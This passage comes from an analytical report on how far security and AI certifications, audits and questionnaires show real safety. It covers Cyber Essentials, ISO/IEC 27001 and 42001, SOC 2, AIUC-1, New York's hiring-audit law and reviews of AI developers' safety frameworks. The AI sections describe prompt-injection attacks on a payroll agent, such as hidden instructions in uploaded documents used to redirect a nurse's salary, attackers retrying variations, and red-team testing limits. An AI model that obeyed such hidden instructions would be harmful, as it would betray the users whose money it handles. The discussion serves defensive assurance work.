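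The reported reduction in insurance claims also rose from 60% to 92% in two years. NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) put certified small and medium-sized businesses at 60% less likely to need to claim. A year later the NCSC reported 80% fewer claims, which DSIT describes as a comparison with organisations that had the same policy but no certificate. Over the two years, the relative claim rate fell fivefold, from 40% to 8%, while the basic set of controls stayed the same. Better security is unlikely to explain all of that drop. A small number of claims, a different comparison group or a change in who held the policy could each have affected the figure.

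The government's page *Cyber Essentials scheme* also changes the meaning of the 92% figure by attributing it to organisations with the Cyber Essentials "controls in place". The insurer's data concern certificates, so an organisation with the controls but no certificate would be wrongly grouped with those that lack the controls. In a 2023 government survey, 61% of large businesses said they had all five controls, about twice the share that were certified.

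St James's Place, a wealth management company, requires Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of partner firms and, according to IASME, reported a fall of about 80% in security incidents. Because the requirement covers every firm, it is a better starting point for research than a comparison of volunteers, in which the more careful firms may be the ones that choose certification. However, the 80% is the company's own before-and-after figure, and incidents might have fallen anyway.

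### Whether certified organisations are safer

Certificates can attract untrustworthy applicants. The economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites with and without TRUSTe's privacy seal, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. About 5% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with about 2.5% of the others. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites.

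Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A seal helps a dubious site much more than it helps a well-known shop, so a certifier that rarely rejects applicants will end up with too many dubious sites. BBBOnline, a competitor of TRUSTe, had somewhat stricter requirements, and sites with its seal were slightly more trustworthy than average. The study's main weakness is that SiteAdvisor's tests did not measure exactly what TRUSTe certified, because a site can follow its privacy policy and still send too much email. About 95% of sites with a TRUSTe seal were trustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, but a customer who used the seal to choose between two sites would, on average, have done slightly worse than one who ignored it.

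HITRUST's figure of 99.62% of certified environments without a reported breach looks much more favourable, but it is hard to interpret without the rate for similar uncertified environments. It also can't be compared directly with breach rates for whole companies, because an environment is only part of a company. Suppose a company has ten separate systems, each with a 0.4% chance of a breach in a year, so that the whole company has about a 4% chance. Only one system is certified. Someone who compared that system's 0.4% with the company's 4% would conclude that certification prevents nine out of ten breaches, although in this example it prevents none.

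The research on ISO/IEC 27001 is thin. *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001* (Mirtsch, 2023) surveyed 180 German organisations, 53 of which had adopted the standard. It concludes that adopters had fewer security breaches, but its figures show that they had more.

| Had an incident | ISO/IEC 27001 adopters | Other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 16 (30%) | 28 (22%) |
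| No | 18 (34%) | 72 (57%) |
| Don't know | 8 (15%) | 19 (15%) |
| No answer | 11 (21%) | 8 (6%) |
| Total | 53 | 127 |

The second column comes from subtracting the adopters from the full sample. Adopters had fewer incidents, 16 against 28, but their rate was eight points higher. In a sample this small, that gap could easily be chance.

The higher rate does not mean that the standard causes breaches. Adopters were more often very large organisations, which attract more attacks, and they may also be better at noticing them. Earlier breaches do not seem to have prompted adoption, since responding to a specific event was among the lowest-rated motives. Only 20 of the 53 adopters were certified, and the table does not separate them from the rest, so it can't show whether certification makes a difference. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*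 (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, June 2026) repeats the error by citing the survey as evidence that certified organisations had fewer breaches.

Two other results suggest that a certified management system does not guarantee basic technical security. According to Gandal and colleagues, a 2022 study of Norwegian electricity grid operators found that ISO/IEC 27001 certification had mixed effects on technical security. DSIT surveyed 53 organisations that were certified to ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. Both findings are consistent with how ISO/IEC 27001 works, since it lets a company choose its own controls and accept some risks.

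SOC 2 reports are harder to study than certificates because suppliers give them to customers and don't have to list them in a public register. To compare breach rates, a researcher first has to find out which companies had a report, what it covered and whether the auditor's opinion was favourable.

### Why it means little that no certified firm was among the largest breaches

PECB, a company that sells ISO/IEC 27001 certification and training, looked at a list of major data breaches and found that none of the affected companies held the certificate at the time. It took this as evidence that certification could have prevented such breaches.

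This ignores how common certificates were to begin with. PECB reports about 24,000 certified companies worldwide in 2014. If a million companies held enough data to suffer a major breach, 2.4% of them were certified. If certification also made no difference to security, the chance that ten breached companies would include no certified one is 0.976^10, or about 78%, so PECB's finding would be likely even if the certificate were useless. If half of the companies at risk had been certified, the chance would be about 0.1%, and the same finding would be hard to explain by chance.

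The claim also has a selection problem, because PECB looked only at companies that had suffered a breach. To find out whether certification lowers the risk, we would need to compare them with similar companies that had no breach. For example, it would suggest a benefit if 5% of the breached companies and 20% of the others were certified, but not if both shares were 5%. A thesis by Pandey has the same limitation. It compares certified and uncertified organisations among 40 major breaches and identifies access control, operations security and supplier relationships as the main areas for prevention. This can show what went wrong at those organisations, but not whether certified organisations were less likely to suffer a major breach.

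Some of the breached companies had adopted parts of the standard without a certificate. PECB argues that the companies either had not implemented the standard or had not done so "properly". By that reasoning, no breach could count against the standard, because any breach would show that the company had implemented it badly.

### What stock-market studies measure

Researchers have studied how share prices react to ISO/IEC 27001 certificates more than they have studied breaches, probably because breaches, unlike share prices, are often not public. The usual method is an event study. The researcher works out how a share normally moves with the market and uses this to predict its return for the days around an announcement. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one.

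*The stock market impact of information security investments* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) gives the example of Capita, an outsourcing company whose subsidiary renewed its Cyber Essentials certificate on 6 December 2017. The market's movement that day implied a return of 0.039% for Capita's shares, but they rose by 0.787%, so the abnormal return was 0.748%.

The results of studies of this kind differ even in the direction of the effect. Deane and colleagues studied 111 US announcements of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates between 2005 and 2015 and found an average abnormal gain of 0.72% over two days. Malliouris and Simpson examined 76 certificates from many countries and found losses. Özmen and colleagues describe two smaller studies, of 32 and 25 firms, that found no significant benefit. They also cite a study of 143 US-listed firms that linked certification to higher profitability and productivity,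 which again are not measures of security.

Malliouris and Simpson found an average gain of about 0.75% over five days across 145 Cyber Essentials certificates. The median gain was 0.35%, and the effect was not statistically significant in tests that give less weight to extreme cases.

Even a consistent result would measure what investors expect, not how secure a company is. Investors usually can't see whether a company closes former employees' accounts, but they know that a certificate may bring in new customers. The UK government, for example, requires Cyber Essentials for some contracts. Investors may also worry about the cost of certification, or suspect that the company is reacting to a breach it hasn't disclosed. If the two results from Malliouris and Simpson measured security, they would mean that a basic certificate makes companies safer and a much broader one makes them less safe,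 which is hard to believe.

The size of the gains also suggests that investors expect benefits beyond fewer breaches. For a company worth $10 billion, a 0.72% rise is $72 million. Özmen and colleagues cite IBM's estimate that an average data breach costs $4.88 million, so the certificate would have to prevent about 15 average breaches to justify the rise through security alone. A few breaches cost far more than the average, but new business is a simpler explanation.

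### What kind of study could settle it

The best design would be a randomised experiment, like the one on pollution auditors in Gujarat. A government could recruit small companies that want help with security and assign them at random to three groups. The first would get help putting controls in place, the second would get the same help and also have to pass an assessment, and the third would wait a year. Comparing the first group with the third would show whether the controls work, and comparing the first with the second would show what the assessment adds.

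The UK's Funded Cyber Essentials Programme could have included a test of whether certification makes organisations more secure. According to IASME, the programme helped 311 small organisations get Cyber Essentials Plus at no cost. If more organisations had applied than it could help, a lottery for the places would have created a fair comparison group.

But 311 is probably too few. If 10% of companies have a serious incident each year and the programme halves that to 5%, researchers need about 430 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If incidents are rarer and the programme cuts the rate from 2% to 1%, they need about 2,300 in each group. Dropouts also increase the number needed. In the first example, if only half of the companies assigned to the programme complete it and the rest get no benefit, each group needs about 2,000.

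The researchers would also need to measure incidents in the same way for every group. Insurance claims wouldn't be comparable if only some companies have free cover, and companies may report more incidents as they get better at noticing attacks. Outside testers could make identical simulated attacks on all the groups and check the same controls. This would give results sooner than waiting for real breaches, though it would show only how companies cope with the attacks the testers choose.

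Researchers don't need an experiment to find out whether certified companies are safer. A government could add a question about certificates to a compulsory survey like Israel's and survey the same companies every year. Researchers could then see whether certified companies had fewer incidents in the following year than uncertified ones of similar size and industry. A hospital choosing a supplier could use this result whether or not the certificate had caused the difference. DSIT's evaluators considered surveying organisations before and after certification, but chose to compare separate groups partly because it was quicker.

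*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, June 2026) combines public reports of ransomware attacks with several years of records on the security products that firms use. It compares attacked firms with similar firms that were not attacked to see how firms change their defences after an attack. That is the reverse of the hospital's question, but the records also show which products a firm had before an attack, which the Israeli survey could not. Researchers could use the same kind of data to test whether firms with particular defences later suffered fewer attacks. They would still have to add which firms held a certificate and what it covered, and the product records don't show whether a firm has set up a product correctly.

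## Audits, certificates and questionnaires for AI governance

Suppose the payroll company adds an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions as well as answering questions. *What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026) gives browsing the web and running code as examples of such actions. The payroll agent answers nurses' questions about their pay and prepares changes to their bank details. A criminal might try to trick it into sending a nurse's salary to another account. It might also give wrong answers about overtime with no criminal involved.

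The company describes the agent as "aligned with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework". The outcomes in that framework are just as open to interpretation as those in the Cybersecurity Framework. For example, Measure 2.7 calls for an organisation to evaluate and document an AI system's security and resilience. A company that tested its agent, found that one trick in five worked and recorded this has arguably achieved the outcome. The hospital therefore needs to see the test results as well as confirmation of testing.

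It also helps to separate three kinds of claim about the agent:

- **Governance**: somebody is responsible for the agent, has assessed its risks and approves changes to it.
- **Infrastructure**: the company protects the servers, accounts and data that the agent uses.
- **Behaviour**: the agent does what it should when a nurse, or a criminal, types something.

Accountants and certifiers have long experience with the first two. Behaviour is harder to assess because the same request can produce different answers on different days, and the company or its supplier can replace the underlying model overnight.

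### SOC 2 and the AICPA's draft criteria

Accountants can already examine AI controls under the current SOC 2 criteria. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* explains that a company's use of AI may affect its system description, its risk assessment and its commitments to customers. Baker Tilly suggests controls for the processing integrity category, such as logging errors in a model's output and correcting bias or drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change). But that category is optional, so a payroll company that runs an AI agent could leave it out and still get a clean report on the security of the agent's servers.

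In October 2026, the AICPA published draft criteria that mention AI directly. According to Umesh, the new points of focus cover:

- AI governance and the monitoring of models
- prompt manipulation, in which someone words a message or hides text in a document so that the model ignores its rules
- data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from
- the management of training data
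- the disclosure of AI-generated output
- the risks of automated decisions.

The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. A company that waits until then and chooses a twelve-month period would probably not have a report under the new criteria until early 2029.

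Because these additions are points of focus, accountants don't have to assess each one. The payroll company could therefore receive a favourable opinion under the new criteria even if the accountant never checked its defences against prompt manipulation. A careful accountant would probably check them for an agent that handles bank details, but the hospital would have to read the list of tests to be sure.

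Accountants also need the skills to do this work. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) announced a joint paper with the AICPA, which argues that accountants' standards and professional oversight suit them to AI assurance. Melissa Robertson, who co-wrote the joint paper, acknowledged that many firms were still exploring the service. The argument is convincing for governance and infrastructure, because an accountant who can sample 25 changes to payroll software can do the same for an agent's settings. Judging the quality of a set of simulated attacks on a language model takes different expertise, and KPMG includes the team's competence among the matters to consider.

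### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its auditors

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. It works much like ISO/IEC 27001 but has its own 38 reference controls, which cover areas such as data quality, the AI system life cycle, information for users, and suppliers.

The standard's most useful addition is an impact assessment, in which the company considers what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and society. The payroll company therefore has to consider the nurse whose salary goes to a criminal, as well as its own losses. But the company still decides which consequences are acceptable. The standard sets no maximum for how often an attacker may succeed in manipulating an agent, so one certified company's agent could be far easier to fool than another's.

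A company can be certified as a developer, provider or user of AI, so the hospital should check that the certificate's scope includes the payroll agent. A certificate that covers only the software the company uses to recruit its own staff would be irrelevant.

In July 2025, ISO (2025) released ISO/IEC 42006, a set of AI rules for certifiers. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. AIQI's *ISO/IEC 42006 Course* describes the additions as AI-specific requirements on competence, impartiality, audit time and process. Audit time matters because certifiers compete on price, and one that sends a single auditor for a day can undercut one that sends two for a week. A common rule for calculating audit time restricts this kind of undercutting.

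An accreditation body can use ISO/IEC 42006 to decide whether a certifier is fit to certify. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* reports that BSI, a British certification body, has accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from three such bodies, including UKAS. This supervision should make audits more consistent, but the auditors still assess a management system. They might ask how the company tests its agent and read some of the results, but they don't attack the agent themselves.

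### How AIUC-1 tests an agent

AIUC-1 does include such attacks. The US startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched this standard for AI agents in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

For certification, an outside auditor, such as BSI or Schellman, reviews the company's policies and controls, and AIUC runs technical tests on the agent. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) describes a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls, and quarterly red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that a company that already has AI governance in place may be able to get certified in 5 to 10 weeks.

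The accounting firm KPMG recently received a certificate for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff by voice to collect their expertise. KPMG (2026) announced in August that the agent had gone through more than 900 technical tests for problems including invented facts, harmful content and prompt injection. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told the news site CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities, but that the certificate does not make the agent immune from risk and KPMG would have to keep monitoring and testing it.

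The formula for a clean audit sample gives a rough idea of what such a result can establish. Suppose testers make 900 independent attempts, drawn at random from the requests that an agent will receive, and see no serious failures. The upper bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/900) ≈ 0.33%

At this upper bound, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a month could still have about 33 serious failures a month. The bound for any one danger is looser because fewer tests cover it. If only 150 of the 900 tests involved prompt injection, the upper bound for that kind of failure would be about 2%.

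Attackers make the problem worse because they can try many variations of a request and keep the one that works. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the company may block an attacker after the first few. But a low failure rate in testing matters much less if an attacker can keep trying without anyone noticing.

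AIUC-1 also allows weaker evidence. It doesn't define "AI agent", as Zeltser points out, so the company decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. A certificate for an agent that only answers questions about pay would not cover a later version that can also change bank details. According to CompliancePoint, some of the controls on catastrophic misuse begin "Implement or document". Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and society, and advises buyers to check what specific testing was done.

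Even so, these tests provide evidence generally missing from the other routes. If the hospital worries most about a stranger persuading the agent to redirect a salary, the results of 150 such attempts would be more useful than any number of policies on responsible AI.

### One company with several roles

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. HITRUST combines some of these roles in security, but AIUC's insurance business adds a further complication. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated.

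AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused claims. This is a better argument than most certifiers can make, since they normally collect a fee and pay nothing if an agent they certified fails. But its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear.

Suppose AIUC can earn $30,000 by certifying and insuring an agent that it suspects is unsafe, and that the agent's faults add a 5% chance of a $1 million claim, an expected cost of $50,000. If AIUC bears all of that cost, it loses $20,000 on average by passing the agent. If other insurers take 80% of the risk, AIUC's expected cost falls to $10,000, and it gains $20,000 on average. These figures are invented, but a buyer could ask AIUC what share of the risk other insurers actually take. AIUC also pays no claims for companies that get certified without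 buying insurance, or for harm that the policy excludes, such as a nurse missing a rent payment because a salary arrived late.

The auditors have a more familiar conflict, because the company being certified chooses its own auditor. AIUC does the technical testing, so a lenient auditor can't alter those results, though it could still accept weak documents. Buyers also put some pressure on AIUC-1 to be strict, since they have good reasons to want strict requirements for the AI agents they buy. KPMG describes a consortium of more than 250 security leaders from large companies who help shape the standard. But some members also have other interests. KPMG joined the consortium when it announced its own certificate, and AIUC's co-founder mentioned the possibility of "a broader assurance relationship" with the firm.

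In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering for accountants based on SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Journal of Accountancy's *Audit & assurance* describes it as a pilot that should fully launch in early 2027.

The partnership could make AIUC-1 more credible because accountants have rules on independence and other accountants review their work. But the AICPA, which has spent much of 2026 warning its members about depending on software vendors, is now linking its name to a company that profits from both certificates and insurance. Once the offering launches, buyers should check who approves the assessors and who can overrule AIUC's test results. If AIUC still controls both, the accountants' independence will cover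 only part of the process.

### Questionnaires and the STAR registry

The Cloud Security Alliance has adapted its cloud services questionnaire for AI. In July 2025 it published the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of 243 control objectives in 18 areas. Companies use the accompanying questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, to report whether and how they meet these objectives. The catalogue divides responsibility among the companies involved, such as the one that trains a model and the one that builds a product with it. This division matters for the payroll agent because the payroll company probably rents its model from an AI developer and can't vouch for how the developer trained it.

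STAR for AI is the Alliance's programme for publishing the results. A company can list its completed AI-CAIQ as a self-assessment in the public STAR registry, which also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Since June 2026, companies already in the registry have been able to add a mark showing that they hold an AIUC-1 certificate. The Alliance contributed to AIUC-1, so it is not a neutral observer.

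A single listing can therefore combine unverified answers, an audit of a management system and the results of simulated attacks. This is convenient for buyers who know the difference, but buyers in a hurry may think that someone has tested everything in it.

The Alliance also offers a service that uses a language model to score written answers. It can probably detect an answer that is vague or doesn't address the question. But a false answer can be clear and complete, and the service can't check whether the payroll company tested its agent last month.

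A company can answer "yes" to "Do you test your agent against prompt injection?" as easily as to a question about leavers' accounts. The hospital would learn more by asking: "Which model version is the agent using today? When did you last test that version? How many attempts to change bank details did you make, and how many succeeded?" A company that has never run such a test would find it hard to answer these questions without admitting that or inventing figures.

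### What governments ask for when they buy AI

Governments can write AI requirements into contracts. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-22, which sets out how US federal agencies should buy AI. Under the memo, agencies must bar vendors from using non-public government data to train publicly or commercially available AI without explicit consent. It also calls for terms that let agencies monitor a system's performance and require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features.

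A second memorandum, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, covers large language models. It implements an executive order that requires models bought by the government to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask vendors for at least four things: an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or system, guidance for users, and a way for users to report problems.

These are mostly requests for the vendor's own documents, so they are closer to a questionnaire than to an audit. A vendor's description of its model can be very informative, especially if it includes test results, but the vendor chose the tests. Ideological neutrality is also harder to check than multifactor authentication, because two honest reviewers can agree on what a model's answer says but still disagree on whether it is neutral.

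The notice requirement is probably the most useful one for the hospital to copy because it has a definite test, unlike a claim of trustworthiness. The test is whether the vendor told the customer before the change.

### One agent with all three kinds of evidence

Suppose the payroll company now has a SOC 2 Type 2 report, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates, and a completed AI-CAIQ, all with the agent in scope. The table shows how far the hospital could rely on each.

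| Evidence | Governance | Infrastructure | Behaviour | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Good for the oversight and approval controls that the accountant tested | Strong for the period it covers | Weak, unless the accountant tested the agent's output | Results on servers and accounts mostly still apply; tests of output don't |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Strong: auditors reviewed how the company assesses and manages AI risks | Limited | Weak: auditors may read the company's test results | Remains valid; a later visit may check how the company handled the update |
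| AIUC-1 certificate | Some, from the yearly audit | Some, for safeguards around the agent | Strongest: testers attacked a particular version | Remains valid, but the test results describe the old version until the next retest |
| AI-CAIQ | The company's own account | The company's own account | The company's own account | May be wrong until the company revises it |

AIUC tests the agent on 1 April, and none of 150 attempts to redirect a salary succeeds. On 20 April, the AI developer that supplies the agent's model replaces it with a newer one. The new model follows instructions better, which makes it more helpful to nurses, but it may also be more likely to follow instructions that a criminal has hidden in an uploaded document. The next quarterly test is around 1 July, so for about ten weeks the company has a valid certificate for an agent whose current behaviour AIUC has not tested.

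The SOC 2 report may miss the update. The accountant tests whether the company approves changes before making them by checking a sample from the company's list of changes. If the developer replaced the model without the company doing anything, the update might not be on that list, just as a departure nobody reported might not be on a list of leavers. The ISO/IEC 42001 auditors could ask how the company learns of its supplier's updates, but they might not return until the following year.

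Some controls don't depend on the model. Suppose the payroll software holds every change of bank details until an employee has phoned the nurse on the number already on file, and the agent has no permission to release the change. A new model might be easier to fool, but the criminal would still have to get past the phone call. An accountant can test this control in the ordinary way, by picking 25 changes and looking for a record of each call. The result would still be useful after the model was updated, provided nobody had given the agent new permissions.

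The hospital should therefore give more weight to this control than to any test of the agent's behaviour, at least for bank details. It can't do the same for every risk, because a phone call doesn't protect a nurse who asks about maternity pay, gets a confident wrong answer and plans around it. To manage that risk, the hospital needs evidence about the current model's answers.

Its contract could require the payroll company to state which model version it uses, give 30 days' notice of a change, and repeat the most important tests before switching. But a newer model may fix a security flaw, and a month's delay would leave it open. An exception for urgent fixes, with tests to follow within a few days, would mostly solve this problem. Zeltser similarly advises buyers to identify the model versions that an audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

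### New York City's hiring-algorithm audits

New York City has tried making outside audits of AI compulsory. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

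The central calculation is simple. For each group by sex and by race or ethnicity, the auditor works out the selection rate, which is the share of candidates whom the tool selects. The impact ratio compares it with the highest rate of any group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate

If the tool selects 200 of 400 men (50%) and 90 of 300 women (30%), the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. A long-standing US federal guideline treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6, keep using the tool and comply with the audit requirement. The employer might be breaking other laws against discrimination, however. The audit doesn't test whether the tool picks people who are good at the job.

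Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates that an applicant could find. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have concluded that the law doesn't apply to theirs, since the city's rules cover only tools that largely determine or override a human decision. Employers make that judgement themselves and don't have to publish it, so outsiders can't tell an employer with no tool from one that has a tool and is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

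The rule also gives employers a reason not to publish poor results. Publishing a poor ratio could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination claim, while the penalty for not publishing is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones. An employer with a bad result may find it safer to decide that the law doesn't apply because a recruiter makes the final choice. The published audits would then make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

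The New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that New York City's consumer protection department had received only two complaints about these hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of those about hiring tools never reached the right department.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The cases are only potential because the auditors, like the students, had difficulty telling which tools the law covers, but a few borderline judgements can't explain a gap this large. The audit is a rare example of an AI compliance check being repeated and the difference published.

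The city's experience is a warning for voluntary AI frameworks, which give companies even more freedom. Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor, a set formula and publication, yet outsiders still can't tell who is complying. A public list of which employers use which tools would help more than a better formula. Similarly, the hospital needs a complete list of where the payroll company uses AI before it asks for an audit of that AI.

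### Laws that reward the use of a framework

Some US states encourage companies to follow a voluntary framework by offering them legal protection. Ohio started this in 2018 with its Data Protection Act. A company sued over a data breach for failing to take reasonable precautions has a defence if its written security programme "reasonably conforms" to a framework the act recognises. These include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the ISO/IEC 27000 family. The company must also follow the programme, and it bears the burden of proof.

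Texas has two such laws, one for security and one for AI, and Colorado wrote a similar defence into its 2024 AI act.

| Law | What the company has to show | What it gains | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Data Protection Act (2018) | A written security programme that reasonably conforms to a listed framework | A defence against certain lawsuits over a data breach | Since November 2018 |
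| Texas SB 2610 (2025) | A suitable security programme, with lighter requirements for the smallest firms | Protection from punitive damages, for firms with fewer than 250 employees | Since September 2025 |
| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (2025) | It found its own violation, for example through attack testing, or through internal review while substantially following NIST's AI framework for generative AI or a similar one | Protection from liability in a case brought by the state | Since January 2026 |
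| Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024 | It found and corrected its own violation, and otherwise followed NIST's AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | A defence in a case brought by the state | Postponed in 2025 from February to 30 June 2026, with a replacement under discussion in 2026 |

None of these laws requires a certificate or treats one as conclusive. A payroll company in Ohio could offer a court its SOC 2 report or ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as evidence, but the other side could point out that the assessment left out the system that leaked the data. The court would then have to decide what it means to conform to an outcome such as "Incidents are contained".

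The protection is also narrower than "safe harbour", the term lawyers often use for these laws, implies. Ohio's defence applies to tort claims (claims for careless or wrongful harm), not to breach of contract. If the payroll company promised the hospital to keep an offline backup and didn't, following NIST's framework would not excuse it under this law. The Texas AI act mainly prohibits intentional misuse, such as building a system to discriminate unlawfully, so a company whose agent makes honest mistakes may have little need for the act's defence.

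Supporters argue that such laws give companies a reason to invest in security before a breach, and that small firms especially respond better to a reward than to the distant threat of a lawsuit. This is plausible, but companies can also respond by producing documents for a future court case. The Texas and Colorado AI laws partly guard against this by rewarding companies for finding their own violations. To qualify in Colorado, a company also had to fix the violations it found, which is better evidence of a working programme than written policies are.

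Colorado also shows the risk of planning around such a reward. In addition to the defence in the table, its 2024 act would have created a presumption that companies following its requirements had taken reasonable care. The legislature then delayed the act, and a 2026 proposal would replace much of it with narrower rules on disclosure. A company that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 mainly for legal protection would need to check which version of the law applies before relying on that protection.

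## Outside review of AI developers' own safety frameworks

The payroll company's agent runs on a model rented from an AI developer, and the payroll company can't check how that developer tested it. Many leading developers have published a frontier safety framework, a document that sets out how a developer of the most capable AI models will assess and limit severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI itself. Twelve companies had such a framework by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The public has to decide whether to believe these developers, as the hospital does with the payroll company.

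### When the company under review writes the rules

An AI developer writes its entire safety framework and can revise it, whereas a company that follows NIST's Cybersecurity Framework chooses its own target but can't change the 106 subcategories.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't commit to following alone.

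Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the policy's rewrite adds that the company could always revise it, although readers easily got the impression that the company had bound itself to it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

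Smaller revisions can matter too. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them. Since May 2026 it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that its models might significantly help people trying to build these weapons but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording better fits the danger it has in mind. That may be true, but a reviewer who only compares the company's conduct with the current text has no reason to check whether the change was justified.

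Frequent revision also complicates the reviewer's work. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its safety framework by July 2026, five of them that year. Its framework page, updated on 2 December, still lists July's version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026). A reviewer covering the calendar year 2026 would have to apply six versions: the five issued that year and version 2.2, which was still in force in January. Anthropic does publish each version by the day it takes effect, with a list of changes. Its board must approve any changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body within the company.

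### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance review checks whether an organisation follows its own framework, while an adequacy review checks whether following the framework would keep the risk acceptable. If a developer promises to test its models for dangerous abilities every six months, a compliance reviewer checks the dates of the tests. An adequacy reviewer asks whether six months is too long for a company that releases a new model every two months, and whether the tests would detect the abilities.

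A developer might follow a weak framework perfectly, as the payroll company does when it keeps all its backups online after properly accepting the risk. Another developer might miss several deadlines in a strict framework and still be much safer than the first.

Homewood and colleagues think compliance reviews are likely to make developers keep more of their promises. They cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and they note that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't reported to senior management. A favourable result could also reassure competitors, who might otherwise feel pressure to release models with less testing. This is plausible, but it relies on analogy because hardly anyone had reviewed an AI developer this way when they wrote.

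### Six decisions about a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues divide the design of a review into six decisions and suggest three packages of answers.

| Decision | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm with a firm that evaluates AI models | A Big Four firm with experts on the relevant risks |
| What the reviewer sees | Structural information | Structural and procedural information, and staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical information |
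| How the reviewer assesses compliance | Against the framework as written | Against a short set of controls | Against a full set of controls |
| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | The overall result, with a private summary for key stakeholders | A summary, with private detailed results for key stakeholders |
| What happens after a failure | No delay to any work | Some work waits until a few key areas comply | Some work waits until key areas comply |
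| When | As the need arises | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The kind of information in the second row probably makes the most difference. For a filter that stops a model from answering questions about making biological weapons, structural information, such as an organisation chart, shows who is responsible. Procedural information, such as an internal manual, shows how they are supposed to run the filter. Operational information, such as interviews with staff, may reveal whether anyone follows the manual. Only technical information, from the code and the monitoring systems, shows whether the filter is switched on.

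Possible reviewers have different skills. Accountants know how to sample records and document a test, while evaluation firms know how a model's test results can mislead, so a joint team makes sense. Homewood and colleagues also consider law firms, consultancies and security auditors as reviewers.

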